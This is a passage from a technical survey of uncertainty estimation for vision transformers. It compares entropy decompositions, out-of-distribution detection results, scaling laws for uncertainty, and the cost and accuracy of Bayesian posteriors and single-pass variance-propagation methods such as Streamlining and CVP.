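The left side is the total uncertainty, and the right side is the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Researchers also call the epistemic part the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this split as standard for detecting unfamiliar images, choosing which images to label, and selective prediction.

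Here are three examples with two networks and two classes, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

| Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The epistemic part distinguishes the first two pairs. The third pair is the dangerous case because every number in its row is low, even if the image belongs to neither class and both networks make the same confident mistake.

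Sampling only a few networks also limits the epistemic part, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of networks. That limit is 0.693 for two networks, while total uncertainty can reach 6.9 with 1,000 classes. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) derived a tighter limit for confident predictions. If the averaged prediction gives one of two classes a probability of 0.95, total uncertainty is 0.199. With two networks, the epistemic part is then at most 0.036, which occurs when one network is certain and the other gives that class 0.90. With ten networks, it can reach 0.129. Comparing the epistemic uncertainty of methods that average different numbers of networks is therefore misleading.

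### Tests on unknown classes

Halbheer and colleagues trained ViT-Base models on CIFAR-100 and then tested them on images from CIFAR-10, which has different classes, and on house numbers from SVHN. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images. Each ensemble had 16 members.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Single ViT | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Single ViT with LoRA | 80.1% | 85.9% |
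| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.1% | 52.3% |
| Separately fine-tuned ViTs | 78.9% | 74.8% |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 82.1% | 89.9% |

On SVHN, dropout was close to random guessing on average, and its results varied widely across five runs. Ensembling ordinary ViTs helped on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN. As with calibration, a single network with LoRA did better than 16 ordinary ones. All these methods used the highest class probability as their score, so the experiment does not show whether disagreement would have worked better.

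Christensen and colleagues used convolutional EfficientNets to test whether disagreement between predictions can identify unfamiliar images. They treated the last three classes of CIFAR-10 and MNIST as unknown and sampled predictions with ensembles and dropout. Aleatoric uncertainty often detected the unknown classes better than epistemic uncertainty did, the opposite of what the theory suggests. One likely reason is that an unfamiliar image can resemble several known classes, which makes each network unsure even when the networks agree.

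Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the method. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. Total uncertainty rose for both an ensemble and a Laplace approximation. The increase was almost all epistemic for the Laplace approximation but partly aleatoric for the ensemble.

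### Distance from the training images

Another approach needs no posterior. It records the feature vector $\phi(x)$ that enters the last layer for every training image, then computes each class's mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. An unfamiliar image should be far from every class:

$$d(x)=\min_c\sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance scales each deviation from the mean by the usual variation in that direction. A deviation of 0.5 counts as 0.5 where the training features have a standard deviation of 1, but as 5 where the standard deviation is 0.1. Softmax probabilities for ten classes depend on at most nine directions in ViT-Base's 768-dimensional feature space, so an image can be far from all the training images in the other directions and still get a confidence of 0.99. *OODformer* (2021) applied the Mahalanobis distance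 to ViT features partly because a pretrained transformer already groups similar images together.

The largest comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), tested 18 methods on ImageNet using a convolutional ResNet-50. Its unfamiliar images were corrupted copies rather than new classes. The Mahalanobis distance detected the corruption best, but it was the only method trained to detect corruption of that severity, and its advantage vanished at the next severity level. DDU, another method based on feature density, came last with an AUROC of 67.5%.

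Disagreement was often not the best score in this comparison either. The best method that produced several predictions was a shallow ensemble, which has several heads on one shared network. When the researchers scored it with the entropy decomposition instead of the best alternative score, it performed only as well as an ordinary network.

Distance is a poor guide to mistakes on familiar images, so a user may need a second score. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) reduced each CLIP image vector to 128 numbers, fitted a Gaussian to each class, and averaged the resulting score with CLIP's softmax confidence. The average detected misclassified images better than softmax alone on all five datasets. Methods with probabilistic image or text vectors, including BayesVLM, often did worse than plain softmax.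 All the test images belonged to known classes, so the result applies only to errors on those classes.

*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also measures how far an image lies from all the class Gaussians together. Its method keeps updating the Gaussians with unlabelled test images. This could help when the camera changes, but it might also make an unknown class look familiar after enough updates with images of that class.

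### The contribution of pretraining

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports an AUROC of 96% for telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images. The best earlier method had reached 85%. Halbheer and colleagues' single ViT, pretrained on the much smaller standard ImageNet, reached 75.6% on the same pair of datasets. The two ViTs also differed in other ways, so pretraining may not explain the whole 20-point gap.

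Information about the unknown classes helps further. The AUROC rose to 99% with ten labelled images of each class. CLIP reached 94.8% without any such images when the researchers added the names of the unknown classes to its possible answers. Both results come from an easier problem than detecting something nobody anticipated, such as an unexpected artefact in a hospital image, because the unknown classes were listed in advance.

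The "unknown" classes were new to the classifier but not to the pretrained network, because ImageNet-21k contains many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. Images of a rare disease could be new to both.

It is also unclear whether the transformer architecture itself explains these results. *OODformer* says that most transformers need pretraining on large datasets. *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection* (2023) found that pretrained ViTs seemed better suited to the task than ResNets, but did not determine whether architecture, pretraining or size was responsible.

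### Scaling laws for uncertainty

If disagreement reflects limited knowledge, it should fall as the training set grows. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured how fast. They trained ResNets, WideResNets and ViTs on subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet with images of 32 × 32 pixels. Their methods included dropout, ensembles of five or ten networks, and Markov chains over the first one or two layers, though the ViTs used only dropout. They averaged each kind of uncertainty over a fixed test set and fitted a power law in the number of training images $N$:

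$$\text{epistemic uncertainty}\propto N^{\gamma}.$$

In simple statistical models, $\gamma$ is −1, so doubling the data halves the epistemic uncertainty. If $\gamma$ were −0.5, halving it would take four times as much data.

Power laws fitted most of the results, including those on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large datasets usually leave meaningful epistemic uncertainty, and they use this to argue against the view that Bayesian methods are unnecessary when data are plentiful. But the exponents varied unpredictably with the training choices, so a curve fitted to one model is a poor basis for predicting another's uncertainty. In ResNets trained with dropout and an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss, epistemic uncertainty even rose with more data.

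Pretraining can completely hide the effect of fine-tuning dataset size on uncertainty. For a pretrained language model with a Laplace approximation over its LoRA weights, uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data the researchers used. They attribute this to the huge amount of pretraining data. The same could happen when fine-tuning a pretrained ViT on a small dataset.

Rosso and colleagues also varied the size of the ViTs by changing the patch size and the number of layers and attention heads. With a dropout rate of 0.5, epistemic uncertainty fell as the number of weights grew, for every patch size and depth. Aleatoric uncertainty hardly changed. The power-law exponents were smaller than 0.2 in magnitude, so a ViT with ten times as many weights would have at most 37% less epistemic uncertainty.

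### Do larger ViTs know more?

The fall could mean that larger ViTs learn more from the same images, or that their dropout samples become more alike for reasons unrelated to how much the models have learned. Rosso and colleagues' explanation is closer to the second. They say that larger ViTs form smoother and more stable representations, so switching off different units changes the prediction less.

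A wider layer gives steadier outputs under dropout, regardless of what it has learned. Suppose a unit adds up $n$ equal inputs and dropout removes each with a probability of 0.5. The standard deviation of the sum is then $1/\sqrt n$ of its mean, or 12.5% for 64 inputs and 6.25% for 256.

In ResNets on CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty rose with model size when the posterior was approximated with IVON, but not with dropout. The IVON result is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger networks always have less left to learn, although ViTs might behave differently. The IVON posterior may also have been cold. The appendix lists an effective sample size of 1,281,167, the size of ImageNet's training set, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If the researchers used the listed value, the temperature was about 0.04.

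*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows that disagreement can disappear without any gain in knowledge. Kirsch trained 24 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, divided them into groups, and measured the disagreement between the groups' averaged predictions on SVHN. As the groups became larger, this disagreement collapsed, and detection of SVHN images slowly got worse. The 24 networks were the same throughout, but their disagreement was now within the groups, where the measure did not count it.

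Kirsch suggests that a wide network similarly averages many internal parts. To test this, Kirsch extracted ten subnetworks from one wide network trained on MNIST, and these recovered much of the disagreement found among members of a real ensemble. But their averaged prediction was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's softmax. A similar extraction from MaxViT, a pretrained vision transformer, gave mixed results on ImageNet-V2. Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible.

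Detection does not necessarily get worse when disagreement falls. As Christensen and colleagues' EfficientNets grew from 4 million to 41 million weights, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, but detection of the unknown classes improved. If epistemic uncertainty falls from 0.10 to 0.01 on familiar images and from 0.30 to 0.03 on unfamiliar ones, the images keep the same ranking, so the AUROC does not change. But a threshold of 0.20 chosen for the smaller network would flag nothing on the larger one.

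### Can epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty be separated?

Researchers agree on the arithmetic of the decomposition but disagree about what its two parts mean. Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information, the epistemic part, measures conflict between the sampled networks rather than ignorance. With two classes, a common way to represent knowing nothing is to spread the sampled probabilities of one class evenly between 0 and 1. The epistemic part is then only 0.19 nats, and the aleatoric part is 0.50. The epistemic part rises to 0.69 nats if half the networks are certain of one class and half are certain of the other.

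They also object that the aleatoric part is estimated by a model that may have learned very little. In three of four cases in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it fell as the training set grew, although the test images were no less ambiguous. Adding the two parts to get total uncertainty causes a further problem. Before training, both total and epistemic uncertainty should arguably be at their maximum. If they share the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even for an image that experts could not classify.

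Epistemic uncertainty rises when the predictions spread out around the same average. Entropy is concave, so the spread lowers the average entropy of the predictions and leaves the total unchanged, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. One of their objections, that epistemic uncertainty can fall in this case, is therefore wrong. Their example does not keep the average fixed, since the average moves from 0.70 to 0.50.

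The experimental criticism is harder to dismiss. Mucsányi and colleagues tested 12 methods on ImageNet, using convolutional networks, and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates, where 1 means both rank the images identically. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. *Position* (2025), the critique written with language-model agents in mind, adds that epistemic estimates predict disagreement between human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones do.

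Kirsch defends mutual information, arguing that it measures how much the prediction's uncertainty would fall if the right weights were known. This makes it useful for choosing which images to label, provided that training responds to new data in an approximately Bayesian way. Rosso and colleagues also accept the criticisms but find the measures useful as diagnostics.

Other papers have tried to explain or replace the entropy terms. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives them from the expected loss under the logarithmic score, calculated with the model's own probabilities, and shows how other measures fit into the same framework. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) makes the role of the prior explicit. If the prior allows only one certain label for each image, all uncertainty is epistemic, however uncertain the prediction is.

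A popular replacement uses variance and treats each class separately, an approach that *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) develops. If $p$ is the probability that a sampled network gives to a class with average probability $\bar p$, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]+\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

For two networks that give 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this version and states that it avoids Wimmer and colleagues' objections. Unlike mutual information, variance does keep the epistemic part constant when all the probabilities shift by the same amount. But the epistemic part is still 0.25 for two equally likely, certain and opposite predictions, and only 0.083 for probabilities spread evenly between 0 and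 1. Variance therefore also measures conflict more than ignorance.

A more practical option is to measure ambiguity between known classes and unfamiliarity separately, rather than estimating both from one set of samples. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the Mahalanobis distance with the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. *Position* describes systems in which either score alone can block a prediction. A ViT built this way would reject an image if two known classes were nearly tied or if the image's features lay far from those of every known class.

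## What does a posterior cost in training, memory and prediction?

A variational posterior now takes little more computation to train than an ordinary ViT, but averaging predictions over 50 draws from it takes about 50 times as long as one ordinary prediction. Newer methods approximate the average in a single pass. The most accurate of them takes 2.6 times as long as predicting with one draw on ViT-Base, and on CIFAR-100 it did at least as well as averaging over four draws.

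### Costs for ViT-Base

Halbheer and colleagues timed a ViT-Base with 32 × 32-pixel patches on CIFAR-100, using one A100 graphics processor (GPU). The measured entries below are theirs, and the derived entries are based on their times for one network and on how each method works.

| Method | Parameters stored | Training time per epoch | Forward passes and time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 87 million (measured) | 139 s (measured) | 1 pass, 4.6 ms (measured) |
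| 16 separate networks | 1.4 billion (derived) | 16 × 139 = 2,224 s (derived) | 16 passes, 16 × 4.6 = 74 ms (derived) |
| LoRA-Ensemble, 16 members | 1.12 × 87 = 97 million (measured) | 1,108 s (measured) | 16 passes, 22.7 ms (measured) |
| IVON | 174 million (derived) | About 139 s (derived) | 1 pass per draw, 294 ms for 64 draws (derived) |
| Last-layer Laplace | 88 million (derived) | 139 s, plus one pass through the data at the end (derived) | 1 pass, slightly over 4.6 ms (derived) |
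| Monte Carlo dropout | 87 million (derived) | About 139 s (derived) | 1 pass per draw, 138 ms for 30 draws (derived) |

LoRA-Ensemble takes half as long to train as 16 separate networks and less than a third as long to make a prediction. Each member still needs its own pass through the network, because its attention matrices differ from the first layer onwards. Much of the speed comes from running all 16 members at once on a GPU, since a single small image would leave most of the GPU idle. A server that already processes images in large batches would probably gain less.

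Halbheer and colleagues call their timings indicative. A technical problem forced them to run the separate networks one after another, and the routine that runs the LoRA members in parallel has a fixed overhead that slows down small ensembles. Splitting the members of any ensemble, or the draws from any posterior, across several GPUs would shorten the user's wait without changing the total computation.

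### Training time and tuning

The IVON entry in the table would have been higher a few years ago. In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues measured training times relative to an ordinary network, mostly on convolutional and text models, and an early version of IVON took about three times as long. Monte Carlo dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation added almost no training time, SWAG took up to 1.5 times as long, and Bayes by Backprop over a whole network took five to six times as long.

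Part of this overhead arises because the variational methods drew the weights twice at every training step, which roughly doubles the work. They also could not use mixed precision, which speeds up training by storing some numbers with fewer bits. The current version of IVON normally uses one draw per step, and Shen and colleagues found that it trains about as fast as Adam.

IVON's memory use during training is also close to Adam's, since both keep three numbers per weight. After training, Adam's two running averages can be discarded, but IVON's curvature is still needed to set the width of the posterior. Storing it takes another 0.34 gigabytes for ViT-Base.

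These comparisons leave out the search for good training settings. In their 2025 study of questions about photographs, Wieczorek and colleagues kept most of IVON's default settings but had to adjust the learning rate and the starting curvature. The best values of the two are strongly correlated, so the search is effectively over one number. But across the five transformers in their 2026 paper, the chosen learning rate ranged from 0.02 to 100 and the starting curvature from 0.0005 to 0.5. Five trial runs to find a good setting take as much computation as training an ensemble of five, unless the ensemble also needs tuning.

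### Why prediction is now the main cost

In *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024) timed ViT-Base on a faster H100 GPU, one CIFAR-10 image at a time. Their posteriors covered only part of the last two layers, or only the classification head.

| Random weights | Prediction method | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | One pass | 3.7 ms |
| Last two layers, IVON | 50 draws | 207.9 ms |
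| Last two layers, Laplace | 50 draws | 190.8 ms |
| Last two layers, Laplace | Linearised network | 17.2 ms |
| Last two layers | Streamlining, their single-pass method | 4.4 ms |
| Head, Laplace | 50 draws | 188.7 ms |
| Head, Laplace | Linearised network | 5.5 ms |
| Head, Laplace | Streamlining | 3.8 ms |

Drawing only the head's weights 50 times took almost as long as drawing weights in the last two layers. This suggests that the program repeated the full forward pass for every draw, although a last-layer posterior needs only one. When only the last two of 12 layers have random weights, reusing the tenth layer's output would cut the computation for 50 draws to that of about nine full passes. This saving isn't possible with a posterior over the whole network, because the first layer's weights change with every draw.

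Using fewer draws would help, but it adds random error. Li and colleagues tried 10 to 100 draws with ViT-Base and found that performance levelled off at about 50. Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) used 64 and found no significant improvement with more.

Whether IVON or an ensemble takes less computation overall depends on how many images the model will classify. If each network trains for 50 epochs at the A100 speeds above, training 16 networks instead of one adds about 29 hours. But IVON with 64 draws needs 48 more passes per image than the ensemble, which adds about 0.22 seconds. After about 470,000 images, this extra prediction time exceeds the training time IVON saved. A research test set is far smaller than that, but a busy hospital system or a photo service could classify more.

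### Why Markov chains have stayed with small networks

Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a lot of computation in both training and prediction. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by Izmailov and colleagues uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the accurate version, which treats the weights as the position of a moving particle. To produce one sample, the algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. The number of steps is the path length divided by the step size, so a path of length 1 with steps of 0.001 takes 1,000 steps per sample.

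Every step needs a gradient computed over the full training set, whereas ordinary training updates the weights after each small batch. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) identifies this computation and the storage of many complete networks as major burdens.

Larger networks also need smaller steps. Following the path in steps causes numerical error that grows with the number of weights, and the chance of accepting the end point falls exponentially with the square of that error. Smaller steps reduce the error but make the sampler move through the possible weights more slowly.

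Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, introduced a faster sampling method called MILE. It trains several ordinary networks and starts one chain from each, so the chains don't need time to find good weights. It omits the accept-or-reject test and uses steps small enough to keep the error negligible. Each chain runs for 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning, then 10,000 steps of sampling, with two gradients per step. MILE was up to ten times faster than an approach based on the No-U-Turn Sampler, the leading self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

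Even one MILE chain would be impractical for ViT-Base. A full gradient uses every training image once, as does an epoch of ordinary training, which takes 139 seconds for CIFAR-100 on the A100. At that speed, the chain's 120,000 full gradients would take about 193 days, whereas 50 epochs of ordinary training take two hours. A network of this size might also need a longer chain than the small networks for which Sommer and colleagues chose these settings. Each saved sample would take 0.35 gigabytes, so 1,000 samples would take 350 gigabytes, and using all of them would require 1,000 passes per prediction.

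The largest transformer to have all its weights sampled with a Markov chain may be the ViT with 22 million weights that Sommer and Rügamer cite.

### Passing variances through the network

Variance propagation avoids repeated passes. Instead of drawing weights, it gives every number inside the network a mean and a variance, and works out how each layer changes them. For a single weight $w$ and input $x$ with bias $b$, the output $y=wx+b$ has

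$$\mu_y=\mu_w\mu_x+\mu_b,\qquad \sigma_y^2=(\sigma_w^2+\mu_w^2)\,\sigma_x^2+\sigma_w^2\mu_x^2+\sigma_b^2.$$

Suppose the weight has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1, the input has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and the bias is zero. The output mean is 2 × 1 = 2. The output variance is (0.1 + 4) × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.15. The input's variance times the square of the weight's mean contributes 2.00 of this, the weight's variance times the square of the input's mean contributes 0.10, and the product of the two variances contributes 0.05.

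The layer adds up one such term for each input. The sum is exact if the inputs are independent, but the numbers inside a ViT are correlated because they all depend on the same image features and random weights. Storing the correlations would take too much memory. In ViT-Base, storing them within each patch's vector would multiply the memory for these numbers by 768, and storing them across patches as well would multiply it by about 150,000.

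At a residual connection, the usual rule adds the variance of a block's input to that of its output, as if the two were independent. If the block returned half its input, the sum would be 1.5 times the input and its variance 2.25 times the input's, but the rule gives 1.25. If the block returned minus half its input, the variance would be 0.25 times the input's, and the rule would still give 1.25. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence could be harmful.

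### Streamlining and Calibrated Variance Propagation

Li and colleagues' method, Streamlining, applied variance propagation to ViTs and GPT-2. In 2026, Wieczorek and colleagues introduced Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), which keeps much of Streamlining but changes two of its rules and the final correction.

| Part of the network | Streamlining | CVP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Computes the attention matrix from means only | Same |
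| Activation function | Replaces the curve with a straight line at the mean | Uses the mean and variance for a Gaussian input |
| Layer normalisation | Divides by the spread of the means | Also counts the average variance |
| Correction on held-out data | One scaling factor for the final variance | A scaling factor at each of several key layers |

Propagating variance through attention is difficult because queries and keys depend on the same uncertain input, and softmax is nonlinear. Both methods therefore compute the attention matrix $A$ from means alone and propagate variance only through the values. If a patch takes 0.7 of its output from one patch and 0.3 from another, and each value has a variance of 1, the output variance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Neither method represents uncertainty about which patches to attend to, so the variances of ViT-Base's roughly 14 million query and key weights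 have no effect on the prediction.

ViTs use the GELU activation function, $g(x)=x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Streamlining estimates the average activation by applying GELU to the mean of its input. For the output of the one-weight example, which has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.15, this gives 1.95, while the exact average is 2.00. The error is larger where GELU curves more sharply. With a mean of 0 and the same variance, Streamlining gives 0, while the exact average is 0.48.

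For layer normalisation, Streamlining computes the standard deviation of a vector's $D$ entries from their means $\mu$ alone. CVP uses the expected squared spread,

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2(x)]=s^2(\mu)+\left(1-\frac1D\right)\bar\sigma^2,$$

where $s^2(\mu)$ is the variance across the entries' means and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the entries. If $s^2(\mu)$ is 1 and $\bar\sigma^2$ is 0.5, CVP divides by about 1.22 instead of 1, which makes the normalised means 18% smaller. Before the classification head, this shrinks the logits of an image with uncertain features, much as a separate temperature for that image would.

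Streamlining computes the same means as the mean network until the final step, so it nearly always predicts the same class and changes only the confidence. In CVP, the variances also affect the means, so the predicted class can change.

### How accurate are the single-pass methods?

Li and colleagues reported that Streamlining was often better calibrated than sampling. For a ViT-Base on CIFAR-100 with an IVON posterior over attention weights in the last two layers, 50 draws gave an ECE of 4.7% and Streamlining gave 2.3%. With a Laplace posterior over the same weights, sampling gave 11.4% and Streamlining 1.7%. But Streamlining used a scaling factor fitted on validation images, while the sampled predictions were left uncorrected. A last-layer Laplace approximation with a linearised network had an ECE of 21.7% at 85.0% accuracy, which is possible only if the model was severely underconfident.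 A single fitted scaling factor could remove much of that error, so these results do not show that Streamlining estimates the posterior average more accurately than 50 draws do.

They also found that a posterior over the last two layers gave better accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-100 than one over the head alone, and took this as evidence for giving more layers a posterior. But they fine-tuned only the layers that would receive a posterior, so the improvement may come from fine-tuning more of the network.

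In 2026, Wieczorek and colleagues compared temperature scaling, Streamlining and CVP using the same held-out images. The results below are for ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, with IVON variances for the whole network. Times are relative to one draw.

| Prediction method | Time | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network with temperature scaling | 0.9× | 87.2% | 2.80% | 0.47 | 51.9% |
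| Average of four draws | 4.0× | 87.5% | 1.99% | 0.46 | 56.0% |
| Streamlining | 2.3× | 87.2% | 3.01% | 0.48 | 51.3% |
| CVP | 2.6× | 88.1% | 1.91% | 0.42 | 56.9% |

Streamlining did no better than temperature scaling. CVP had clearly better accuracy and NLL than four draws, but its leads in ECE and coverage were within the error bars. Streamlining took relatively longer here than in Li and colleagues' timings, probably because variances pass through all 12 layers instead of the last two.

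Streamlining did better with the very small ViT on CIFAR-10, where it matched CVP's coverage of 28.9% at 1% risk. Coverage was 27.7% with temperature scaling and 25.2% with four draws. CVP had a lower ECE than Streamlining, at 0.91% against 1.06%.

Wieczorek and colleagues removed parts of CVP to see what each contributed and averaged the results over six benchmarks. Going back to Streamlining's normalisation rule lowered coverage at 0.5% risk from 19.1% to 16.3% but did not worsen ECE. Going back to Streamlining's activation rule raised ECE from 2.2% to 3.5%. Without any scaling factors, ECE was 4.1%, so calibration depends heavily on the held-out images.

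The fitted factor for the logits exceeded 100 in one image-and-text model and fell below 0.1 in another. Either the uncorrected variances poorly estimate the real spread of the logits in those models, or the fitted factors compensate for some other error. CVP's final variance is therefore better understood as a tuned uncertainty score than as a direct measure of the posterior's width.

Four draws are also a weak baseline, because performance levels off only at 50 or 64. CVP can be compared with 64 draws on the image-and-text model BEiT-3, because the 2026 paper reused trained networks from the 2025 one. On VQAv2, the dataset of questions about photographs, the base model reached 24.6% coverage at 1% risk with CVP and 24.7% at best with 64 draws. CVP took 2.3 times as long as one draw, so it kept the gain in coverage in a small fraction of the time needed for 64. It lost the gain in calibration,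 with an ECE of 3.2% compared with 1.8% for 64 draws.

CVP roughly doubles the memory needed for a prediction, because it stores a variance for every weight and every intermediate value. Sampling also stores the weight variances, but not the variances of intermediate values. Wieczorek and colleagues tested only posteriors from IVON and left Laplace posteriors, the detection of unfamiliar images and text generation to future work. All six benchmarks used test images without a deliberate distribution shift, and the only ImageNet model was a convolutional ResNet-50. For that model, CVP raised coverage at 1% risk only from 23.7% to 23.8%, and its ECE of 1.40% was no better than the 1.34% from temperature scaling.

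### Spending the computation on a larger model

One pass through ViT-Large takes about as much computation as four posterior draws from ViT-Base, and the Plex results suggested that it may be the better choice. Sixty-four draws take about as much computation as 16 passes through ViT-Large.

ViT-Base with CVP takes less computation than ViT-Large at prediction time, and about a quarter as much to fine-tune. Its means and variances take up 0.69 gigabytes, compared with 1.2 gigabytes for ViT-Large's 305 million weights, so it could suit a device that cannot run the larger model. But neither Li and colleagues nor Wieczorek and colleagues compared their single-pass methods with a larger deterministic ViT, so we can't tell from their results whether a single-pass method or a larger model gives better probabilities for the same computation.

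In the BEiT-3 results, the larger model is still better for selective prediction, with 32.2% coverage after ordinary training compared with 24.6% for the base version with CVP. That comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the large model, which others had already done. A larger model can also have a posterior, but the 2026 paper reports CVP only for the base version, so it is unclear how much of the large version's gain from 64 IVON draws would remain with a single pass.
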